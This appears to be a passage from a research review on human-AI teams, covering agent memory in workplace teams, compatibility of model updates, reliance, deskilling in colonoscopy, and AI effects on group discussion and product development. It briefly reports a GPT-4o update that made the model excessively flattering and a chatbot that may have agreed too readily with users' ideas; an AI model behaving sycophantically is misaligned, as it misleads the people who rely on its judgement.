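Lindley and colleagues followed two research teams and their own group at Microsoft during 2026. Their group kept its goals, plans and meeting transcripts in a shared repository, and its agents consulted the written goals first. These goals often stayed the same when the group's intentions changed in meetings and while people worked on drafts. The transcripts might have revealed the changes, but there were 186 transcripts, and members found it hard to tell what an agent was taking into account.

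One of the other teams, a group of scientists, had an agent ask them questions one at a time before it began an analysis. Three people gave different answers to one question, having not realised until then that they disagreed. Talking it through helped them agree, but much of the discussion was never recorded in the agent's files. When someone else took over the work, they often received the code without the reasons behind it.

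Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts away from it and has to rebuild it. They propose marking whether a goal is current or superseded, and checking again before any action that would be hard to undo. Before takeoff, for example, the drone agent could ask whether yesterday's search area still applies, but it need not ask before every turn. They haven't tested these proposals. Their evidence comes from small studies, including one of their own workplace, so it can show how records go wrong but not how often.

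*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with "Team Agent", which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The study drew on interviews with 17 users. The agent had a separate memory for each team and took part in the team's chats, documents and bug lists, often without being asked.

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. One user complained that it quoted old or speculative notes as "the law of the land". It also mistook differences between successive drafts for contradictions, and its comments about them took a group of developers away from their work the next morning. In another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 reports of engineering faults. A new employee might make any of these mistakes, but would probably notice the reaction and ask someone how the team worked.

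Users also had trouble finding out what the agent had learned from them. One said that if they asked it to respond less, it would agree, but they couldn't tell where its memory had changed. Others wanted it to remember less. Its developers kept private conversations out of its group memory, which protected users but prevented it from using private information discreetly, as a good project manager would. Some people didn't trust the agent with sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, and moved them to places it couldn't see, so its record of the team was incomplete.

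The agent's memory was sometimes useful. When a manager asked for a good design document, the agent found one that its author had posted a month earlier and that had since got lost in the chat. Several users wanted the agent to earn more freedom gradually, starting with easy tasks as a junior employee would. But the agent's abilities were so uneven that success at one task was a poor guide to the next. One user pointed out that an agent could be very good at finding software faults and still get the social norms wrong.

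Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose users with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews don't show which were more common. Eight of the 17 users had used it for a month or less. Some of the researchers had built the agent, though they had no access to the raw interviews. The study also didn't measure whether teams worked better with the agent, or whether the agent made fewer mistakes as its memory grew.

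### When an update undoes what a person has learned

Even if a team's files survive a change of model, a person's knowledge of the old version may no longer apply. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what users could rely on. Update compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

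compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system have 100 X-rays to check for fractures, 70 of adults and 30 of children. Version 1 of the AI is right about all 70 adults but only 15 of the children. The radiologist has learned this, so she accepts its answers for adults and reads the children's X-rays herself, getting 80 percent of them right. Version 2 is right about 27 of the children but wrong about 7 of the adults.

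| X-rays judged correctly | Version 1 | Version 2, if her habits stay the same | Version 2, if she always accepts its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (70) | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Children (30) | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| Team | 94 | 87 | 90 |
| AI system alone | 85 | 90 | 90 |

After the update, the system gets five more cases right, but the team gets seven fewer right. The radiologist can recover only three of those seven by learning to accept the new version's answers for children. To do better than before the update, she would have to recognise the new errors. If the seven new errors were the only X-rays of patients over 80, she could read those herself and get 5.6 of them right on average, which would bring the team's total to 63 + 5.6 + 27 = 95.6.

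Version 2's compatibility is still fairly high. Of the 85 cases that version 1 got right, version 2 also gets 63 adults and 12 to 15 children right, for a score of 75/85 = 0.88 to 78/85 = 0.92. Another update could also score 0.92 by getting all the adults right but missing seven children that version 1 got right. The team would still get 94 cases right, because the radiologist never relied on the system for children. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish compatibility with the old model from compatibility with what a particular user trusts. Compatibility with the user's trust determines how an update affects a team, but a developer with millions of users can measure compatibility with the old model much more easily.

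An experiment tested the effect of updates with the assembly-line game, in which players learn when to accept the judgement of an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first. Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, some players received a version that was right 85 percent of the time. These players did better than those without an update if the new version made errors only where the old one had, for example on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. But they did worse than those without an update if the new version made new kinds of error, because they had to learn again when Marvin was wrong.

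Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model more accurate, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. (Most updates involve a smaller change than 25 times as much data.) Their remedy is to add a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right:

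total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In the tests, some increase in compatibility lowered accuracy only a little, but further increases lowered it more.

### Recent model changes

Updates to language models can be just as disruptive. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well a passage answered a search query, and counted a grade as right if it matched a human assessor's. They gave every model the same two sets of instructions. One asked for a grade directly, while the other had the model work through a list of questions first.

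| Change of model | Instructions | Accuracy on the first test set | Accuracy on the second test set | Formerly right grades that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Direct | 56% to 36% | 60% to 39% | About half |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | List of questions | 39% to 45% | 50% to 51% | About a quarter |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Direct | 45% to 47% | 52% to 51% | About 5% |

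The last column is calculated from the published figures. Yu and colleagues write that, under the direct instructions, GPT-5 mini got wrong 28 percent of the grades that its predecessor, GPT-4o mini, got right. The 28 percent makes sense only as a share of all grades. GPT-4o mini was right about 58 percent of the time, so if the 28 percent were a share of its correct grades, GPT-5 mini would have been right at least 42 percent of the time, but it was right only about 37 percent of the time. As a share of all grades, 28 percent means that GPT-5 mini got wrong about half of the grades that GPT-4o mini got right.

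The second row matters most for a human partner. GPT-5 mini was more accurate overall with those instructions, but a user who had learned which of GPT-4o mini's grades to trust would have been wrong about a quarter of those grades. The two Gemini versions came out close together and behaved much more alike. How much a person has to relearn depends on the particular update, and the change in average accuracy predicts it poorly.

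It is also hard to predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points, but every update also broke some correct answers. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, while Qwen 3 answered the howler monkey.

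On multiple-choice questions, new errors tended to appear where the old version had been unsure. On one set of programming problems, the old version's confidence predicted new errors little better than chance. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old version. This repaired some errors but discarded some of the new version's correct answers, and it didn't reliably help. They tested models without a separate reasoning phase, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

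Users outside the laboratory often have little say in these changes. According to *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and immediately moved users to GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed posts by people who objected. Some had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its answers, and felt that the change had made this effort worthless. People upset enough to post don't represent all users, and many of those who posted were also attached to the model for other reasons.

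Those users knew that something had changed, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. An update in April 2025, one of 30 disruptions listed in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Someone who had learned to take its approval of a plan as a good sign would then have been misled. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes that users typically have no record of what an update changed. They may not notice the change themselves either, since *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

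### Whether practice leads to calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means relying on a teammate where it is right, and checking or overruling it where it is wrong. The radiologist's reliance on version 1 was well calibrated, although she had stopped checking 70 percent of its answers. The same habit became overreliance with version 2. A fall in checking therefore doesn't show that someone has become complacent unless they also fail to check the cases the system gets wrong.

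People can be slow to change their minds about an AI system even when they get feedback every time. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. They did ten rounds of each. After each round, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67 percent of the 7,200 rounds, their estimate didn't change.

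That looks like a failure to learn, but it may often be reasonable. The researchers compared people's estimates with a standard formula:

new estimate = (*S* × starting estimate + successes) ÷ (*S* + successes + failures)

*S* is the number of past cases the person's starting estimate counts for. If *S* is 10 and someone starts at 80 percent, one correct answer should raise the estimate to (8 + 1) ÷ 11, or 82 percent. A person who answers in multiples of five would still say 80. A wrong answer should lower the estimate to 8 ÷ 11, or 73 percent, which is harder to overlook. People were indeed more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they expected.

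Across all rounds, people moved their estimates about half as far as the formula recommended. When Biswas and colleagues counted only the rounds in which people changed their estimate, the movement was about 95 percent of the recommended amount, though excluding unchanged estimates was bound to raise the figure. The experiment suggests that people can learn how accurate a system is on average. It didn't test whether they learned which cases the system got wrong, which they would need to know to rely on it selectively.

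Evidence from longer use is ambiguous. Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code, who can approve each action in advance or let the agent act without asking. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let it act freely in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of their time.

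But the figures don't show how many serious mistakes either group missed. A user who lets the agent act freely would have to interrupt more often just to catch the mistakes that others catch by refusing permission. The Decoder also notes that the agent itself improved and that experienced users set it more ambitious tasks. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before their 750th session.

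People may also gain less from practice with a partner they believe is an AI system. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams gained more from repeated sessions than teams with a supposed AI member. A human expert secretly controlled that member, so a machine's inability to learn can't explain the difference. Either the teammates adapted less to a supposed machine, or the expert behaved differently when posing as one.

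### Whether people lose skills

A person can rely on an AI system in the right cases and still lose the ability to work without it. Suppose the radiologist originally read 80 percent of all X-rays correctly. After years of accepting the system's answers for adults, her accuracy on them falls to 60 percent. Nobody notices while the system works. When it breaks down, she correctly reads 42 of 70 adult X-rays and 24 of 30 child X-rays, for a total of 66 out of 100 instead of 80.

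The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible polyps on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced such a system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

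Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found polyps less often after using AI than before.

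| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not compared | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, afterwards compared with before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate ended above where it began, mostly because the doctors who found the most polyps did more of the work, rather than because the group kept what it had gained with AI. The top three did 41 percent of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase and 71 percent in the last, while their combined rate hardly changed, from 40 to 41 percent. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

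The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for experienced doctors, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. AI also didn't help those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the drop was a surprise and suggested that overreliance was partly to blame. The study didn't test that explanation directly, though Fortune notes earlier evidence of overreliance on automation in aviation.

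A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent. The evidence also covers only doctors who first learned to do the job without AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so neither study shows what happens to someone who has used AI from the start.

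## What happens to team performance when an AI joins

Adding an AI system can raise a team's score even if its human teammates never learn to predict it, because the system may be good at the job. It can also lower the score by disrupting the teamwork of people who used to work well together. Comparing teams with and without AI therefore can't show whether shared mental models matter. To find out, researchers need to measure how much of a mental model the people and the AI system share, and check whether teams that share more also perform better.

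### Sharing a model with an AI system

According to *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), few studies had tried to do this. The closest finding it describes comes from Hanna and Richards, who studied teams of people and virtual characters. Better shared mental models were correlated with more trust in the artificial teammate, more trust with more commitment to the task, and more commitment with better performance.

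Such a chain doesn't establish that its first and last variables are related. If sharing and trust had a correlation of 0.6, and so did trust and performance, the correlation between sharing and performance could still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. The chain that Hanna and Richards found has a third step, which makes the relationship between its first and last variables even less certain.

In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) studied both shared mental models and performance in the same teams, which had three people, two people and an AI agent, or one person and two agents. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports their conclusion that mixed teams need to communicate their goals clearly and keep discussion focused on actions. But the researchers had no way to evaluate the agents' mental models, so when a person worked with two agents, there was no teammate's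 mental model to compare with that person's.

Shi (2023), in *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics*, describes another experiment led by Schelble, in which 30 teams of three tried to escape from an island in a computer simulation without talking or writing to each other. Half the teams had three students, and the other half had two students and a person posing as an AI, so no team included a real AI. The researchers carefully compared the students' mental models using Pathfinder networks.

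| | Three people | Two people and a supposed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the people's teamwork models | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Similarity of their taskwork models | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Actions per person, easy map (fewer is better) | 106.3 | 110.9 |
| Actions per person, medium map | 118.8 | 124.4 |
| Actions per person, hard map | 133.0 | 127.8 |

Students with a supposed AI teammate did worse on the two easier maps and better on the hard one. Their teamwork models were slightly less alike, but with 15 teams of each kind, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The "AI" was a person, so the result on the hard map shows at most that believing in an AI teammate changed how people played. It doesn't support Shi's conclusion that AI is particularly useful in demanding work.

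People's ratings of how well their team thinks together don't solve the problem either, since *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) found that they did not predict performance. In that study, mixed teams beat all-human teams, and all-AI teams scored highest. In *I See You*, a related study that simulated emergency response, the mixed teams with more than one agent did best. If agents are better than people at a task, each one added will tend to raise the score, whatever the team members know about each other.

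A more informative experiment would vary how much of a mental model people and agents share while keeping the agents' ability constant. The Georgia Tech dissertation *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* describes a design like this, which varies how correct the task model is and how complete the team model is. As with cross-training, though, people with a more complete model may decide better simply because they have more information. The link between performance and what people share with an AI is therefore still an assumption carried over from human teams.

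### What an AI does to the people around it

An AI teammate may also change how people work with each other. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 students in 33 groups. Each group had 18 minutes to discuss by text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded in a storm. Partway through, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI, a small Google model with the persona of a fellow student called "Clever Lamarr".

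The AI took the largest part in the conversation in all 16 of its groups, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), although its messages contained less new information than the students'. A computer analysis scored how much each person's messages picked up on what others had written. Students averaged 0.065 in groups with the AI, about a third lower than the 0.098 in groups without it. Others also picked up less on what these students wrote (0.068 compared with 0.099). Students with an AI teammate felt that voice and influence were less equally shared. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging, though the evidence for that difference was borderline.

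Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation. The correlation was −0.52, but with only 16 groups the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to zero. The researchers also did not vary how much the AI talked, so students who already felt left out may have talked less, giving the AI a larger share of the conversation.

The AI groups also had only two students, while the all-human groups had three, so students in the AI groups had one fewer student to respond to. Nixon and colleagues point out that each student contributed less in the AI groups, although one might expect each to say more with two students than with three. This makes group size less likely to explain the whole difference, but doesn't rule it out.

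In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the management consultant Scott Graffius (2026) argues more broadly that the experiment tested one talkative, fairly weak AI in groups of strangers who had no leader and no agreed roles. A quieter or more capable system might not have had the same effect. He also notes that the study had no strong measure of decision quality. Students who respond less to each other may well make worse decisions, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they did.

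Other studies of student groups suggest how an AI might limit people's contributions. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI teammates wrote nearly four times as many words as human ones. In its own analysis, people followed up an AI's ideas less often than each other's. The paper suggests that they often accepted what the AI wrote without much discussion. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that an AI steered decisions in a wordy, repetitive way while people took on the social roles. This matters for shared mental models because people find out where they disagree by discussing ideas. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with students, all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering everyone's ideas more than teams with an AI did.

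People may also talk less because they believe a teammate is an AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* found less communication in teams with a supposed AI member and suggests this is one reason those teams performed worse. The supposed AI was a human expert, who talked more than the other members did. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), however, AI members affected the quality of discussion and how safe people felt to speak up even when people did not recognise them as AI.

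Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew during the 18-minute session and describe it as immediate, but the session was too short to show whether it would have faded over weeks. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with the same AI teammate in five weekly sessions. Students' opinion of their team's collaboration improved over time, even though they gave the AI low ratings for helpfulness. They may have been getting used to one another rather than to the AI.

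### Words that spread from an AI to a team

People who work with an AI system can pick up its vocabulary and use it with each other. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people use ChatGPT to answer customer complaints. Half used a version instructed to be warm, and half used a version instructed to be formal. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which version each person had used asked them face to face how a customer service team should approach the work.

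People who do the same task will use many of the same words anyway, so the researchers counted the words that each of a participant's remarks shared with that person's own chats and with the chats of someone who had used the other version. Some words were much more common with one version, such as "sorry", which appeared in 35 people's chats with the warm version and only three people's with the formal one. The average remark shared 3.00 words with the participant's own chats and 2.79 with the other person's.

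The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small: on average, one extra word in about every five remarks. Riedl and colleagues estimate roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word remark, which looks high compared with that average.

Their second experiment tested whether an AI also affects what a team pays attention to and how much its members agree. Twenty teams (69 people) spent 40 minutes working out the hidden rules of a puzzle. A voice called the "Puzzle Master" interrupted them at fixed times with recorded messages. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard irrelevant or misleading ones, in either a human or a robotic voice.

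After the voice gave a message, teams were more likely to use its word for an important part of the puzzle. The share of mentions using that word rose by 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 when the hints were useful and the voice sounded human. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, as expected after a hint. Most members didn't consider the voice part of their team, so an AI can have this influence without being accepted as a teammate.

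The results on shared mental models are harder to interpret. After the puzzle, members answered six questions about how much their team agreed on strategy. Teams that had heard unhelpful messages in a human voice reported less agreement, while teams that had heard them in a robotic voice reported more. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to unite against an obviously artificial voice.

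Each version of the experiment had only five teams, and the statistical test treated members of the same team as independent. The survey measured only whether people thought they agreed. Every team heard some version of the voice, so the experiment can show that one kind of AI affects agreement differently from another, but not that teams with an AI agree less than teams without one.

Similar wording may help a team coordinate, since people spend less time working out what a teammate means. It could also hide mistakes. If an AI describes floating debris as "a person in the water" and everyone on the rescue team repeats the phrase, their mental models will look more alike while becoming less accurate. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably spread its wording in the same way. However, a manager can correct a sheet before anyone uses it, and it is much harder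 to do that for everything a language model might write.

### A field experiment at Procter & Gamble

The best evidence that AI can do some of what a human teammate does comes from product development. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in 2024 developing ideas to solve real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

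Expert judges scored the participants' solutions without knowing how the participants had worked. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the published estimates.

| Who developed the solution | Solutions | Average quality | Solutions in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 6% |
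| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 10% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 8% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 60 percent of the time. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also gave people some of the breadth that a colleague from another department provides. Researchers who worked alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI.

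Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long, but length probably does not explain why the judges scored them higher. Among people without AI, longer solutions did not score higher, and the AI groups' initial ideas were better even before anyone had written them up in full.

Whether AI improved teams is less certain. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four if AI made no difference to pairs. The top tenth included about 19 of the 126 pairs with AI and 11 of the 115 without, which could also be chance. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cautiously suggests that about 60 percent of the benefit to individuals came from AI replacing part of what a human colleague does. That estimate depends on the uncertain figure of 0.15. It also assumes that individuals and pairs gain equally from AI's other help, although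 pairs may have less room to improve.

Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for individuals and pairs with AI. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have agreed too readily with what people proposed, while a colleague would have objected to some of it. Participants with AI still ended up with better ideas because they had better ones to choose from.

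Participants in this experiment could read the AI's suggestions, think about them and delete them, so they did not have to anticipate what it would do. A surgeon has less time to react when a robot holds out the wrong instrument. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help with work in which people can check each contribution before using it, but it provides little evidence about work in which two teammates have to act together within seconds.

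Most of the human pairs hadn't worked together before either, and they met only online for the day. One person with AI performed as well as two near-strangers. Two colleagues who had developed products together for years might have done better than both.

Results from faster, more interdependent tasks are less favourable. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) in which teams performed worse with an AI that was better than people at the task, because trust fell and coordination broke down. Drone crews with a synthetic pilot scored about as well as crews with an inexperienced human but were less efficient at each target, and people who played Overcooked with an AI agent did worse than pairs of people at both speeds tested. The agents in the drone and Overcooked experiments were not language models, and today's systems might do better, although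 being a better chatbot doesn't by itself solve problems of timing.

### Whether differences help more than similarity

The Procter & Gamble experiment had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the people added anything to what AI would have produced alone. Researchers call a combination complementary if it does better than either the people or the AI alone, which is a much higher standard than doing better than people alone. In the ChatBench experiment, people who saw GPT-4o's answers were right far more often than people working alone, but slightly less often than GPT-4o.

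That pattern is common. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did worse on decision tasks and better on creative tasks, which fits the results from Procter & Gamble. The AI systems in those experiments are now outdated, but it is still difficult to know when to follow a partner's advice. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on complementarity as mixed and conclude that complementarity depends on whether people understand when and how to rely on the AI.

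Much of this evidence concerns one person receiving advice, which is only a small part of teamwork. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) examined how papers on human-AI teams describe their results. Of 25 studies in which the AI gave advice, 19 used terms that apply to individuals rather than teams. Such studies can show whether a radiologist accepts the right diagnoses, but not how the AI affects coordination between the radiologist and the surgeon.

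Gonzalez and colleagues argue that designers should make use of the differences between people and AI systems. On this view, a hospital that already has surgeons has little reason to train an AI to think like one. An AI can monitor large amounts of data without tiring and keep track of who in an organisation knows what, and it could question a plan that everyone else supports. People can deal with ambiguous cases and take responsibility for the outcome.

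*Collaborating with AI Agents* points out that human colleagues spend time building rapport, supporting each other and repairing quarrels, none of which an AI partner needs. A team that copies these habits with an AI could waste effort, and might do better to keep its messages to the AI strictly about the task. The people in the team still need these habits with each other, however, and the Irvine results suggest that an AI can weaken them.

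The benefit of differences also depends on knowing about them. Suppose an AI system is right on 90 of 100 cases and a person on 80. They may have the same weaknesses, so that the person also gets all 10 of the AI's missed cases wrong, or different ones, so that at least one of them is right on every case.

| | Same weaknesses | Different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which one is right and the other wrong | 10 | 30 |
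| Correct if they always choose the right answer of the two | 90 | 100 |
| Correct if they always follow the AI | 90 | 90 |
| Correct if they toss a coin when only one is right | 85 | 85 |

With the same weaknesses, the person can't improve on the AI at all. With different weaknesses, they could get every case right, but only if they can tell who is right when they differ. If they choose correctly in a share *q* of those 30 cases, they get

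70 + 30*q*

cases right, which is more than the AI's 90 only if *q* is above two-thirds. Differences therefore raise the best possible result without making it any easier to reach.

Members of a mixed team therefore gain little from having identical taskwork models, but the person needs an accurate model of what the AI is good at, and ideally the AI also has an accurate model of the person. Gonzalez and colleagues count shared mental models and training among the factors that determine whether a team achieves complementarity. They cite clinical work in which teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone when the clinicians had learned to question the system and the system gave evidence for its answers.

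People and AI need to agree on more when they must act at the same time. If a robot and a nurse both reach for the instrument tray, they need a convention about who goes first, and having different strengths doesn't help. The case for teammates with different strengths is strongest when a team can divide the work in advance or has time to compare answers, and weakest when its members have to coordinate their movements.

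### How far laboratory results reach

Most of the experiments described here used students, games or simulations. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teams published between 2015 and 2025. The largest group was about general teamwork rather than a particular industry. Games, aviation, military operations, emergency response and healthcare each made up a substantial share of the rest. Since 2020, researchers have moved from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied work in which mistakes matter more.

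The drone-crew experiments concern aviation, a high-risk field, but their participants sat safely at computers, and the most serious mistake they could make was to miss a photograph. A simulation with students can't show whether people who know that a mistake can kill would check an AI's work more carefully or be too busy to check it at all.

Performance was the outcome that the 104 studies examined most often. Their methods differed too much for Kargarnovin and colleagues to combine the scores into an overall estimate or formally rate the quality of each study. The review is therefore a more reliable guide to what researchers have studied than to how large the benefits are. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI, change how much freedom it has as the work proceeds, and see enough of what it is doing without being overloaded.

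Healthcare is one of the few high-risk fields with enough studies for its own review. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite one that found AI often improved clinicians' performance but rarely produced strong complementarity. They also call for more studies that follow teams over time in their normal surroundings. Surgical and flight crews would be good teams to study because they depend heavily on coordination. An experiment with such crews would need to record the crew's performance and what members expect of the AI and of each other, both before the AI is introduced and months later.

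## What can replace familiarity and shared understanding in high-risk work

Hospitals and airlines will probably add AI systems to their teams before anyone has run such experiments. Aviation's substitutes for familiarity, such as crew resource management, rely on what pilots have in common. The National Academies wrote in 2022 that it wasn't clear whether the methods that make human teams more effective also work for human-AI teams.

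The table lists six things people usually get from working together, and what might supply each one when the teammate is an AI system.

| What people get from each other | Condition it needs | Possible replacement with an AI | Evidence so far | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sense of where a colleague is weak | People find the same things hard | Teaching users where the system errs | Helped on one task out of two | Online workers |
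| Understanding of a colleague's job | Each can learn the other's role | Swapping roles in practice | Smoother work with a robot in one experiment | Laboratory volunteers |
| Skill at handling trouble together | Shared memory of past trouble | Practice with varied failures | Reduced overreliance but did not end it | Laboratory volunteers |
| Signs of what a colleague is doing | Many channels of communication | A system that people can observe, predict and redirect | A success in engineering, no controlled comparison | Robot operators in a competition |
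| Agreement on the plan, and correction of mistakes | Both sides notice misunderstandings | Briefings, read-backs and checkpoints | Used widely in human teams, little tested with AI | Pilots and surgical teams, mostly without AI |
| Expectations that stay accurate | Colleagues change slowly | New training after each update | Indirect | Players of an online game |

### Teaching people where a system errs

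Developers could tell users where a system tends to fail, so that users don't have to find out over hundreds of cases. Experts seem to want this. Cai, Winter and colleagues (*"Hello AI"*, 2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about the system's strengths and weaknesses and whether it tended to grade tumours strictly or leniently, which they would also want to know about a colleague. The interviews don't show whether this knowledge would have improved their diagnoses.

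Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested a way to produce such lessons automatically. They first recorded how people did a task alone and when they chose to use an AI system's answer. A program then looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in words and improved the description by comparing cases inside the group with similar ones outside it. A training session then took new users through the groups and taught them when to rely on the AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, users had to describe the groups themselves, and only half got them right.

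Online workers tried the method on two tasks: deciding whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
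| People with AI, told on each case whether to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic light task, trained people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, a result most studies fail to find. Their gain of 5.4 percentage points over untrained people is unlikely to be chance, but some of it may have come from practice. Another group had a reduced version of the training, based on a different program's groups, and scored 80.4 percent. This group did not clearly beat the untrained one, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that the content of their lessons mattered. But the two trained groups, with 50 people in each, were only 2.2 points apart, and that difference could easily be chance.

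Training made no difference on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 answered them correctly far more often than people did, so people had less to gain from overruling it, and its explanations often showed when an answer was uncertain. Telling people on each question whether to use the AI didn't help either, and may have made them do worse.

General lessons about AI are a weaker substitute. A doctor may know that language models make mistakes and still not recognise a particular one. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians trained in AI literacy still tended to follow a language model's wrong diagnoses.

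### Swapping roles and practising failures

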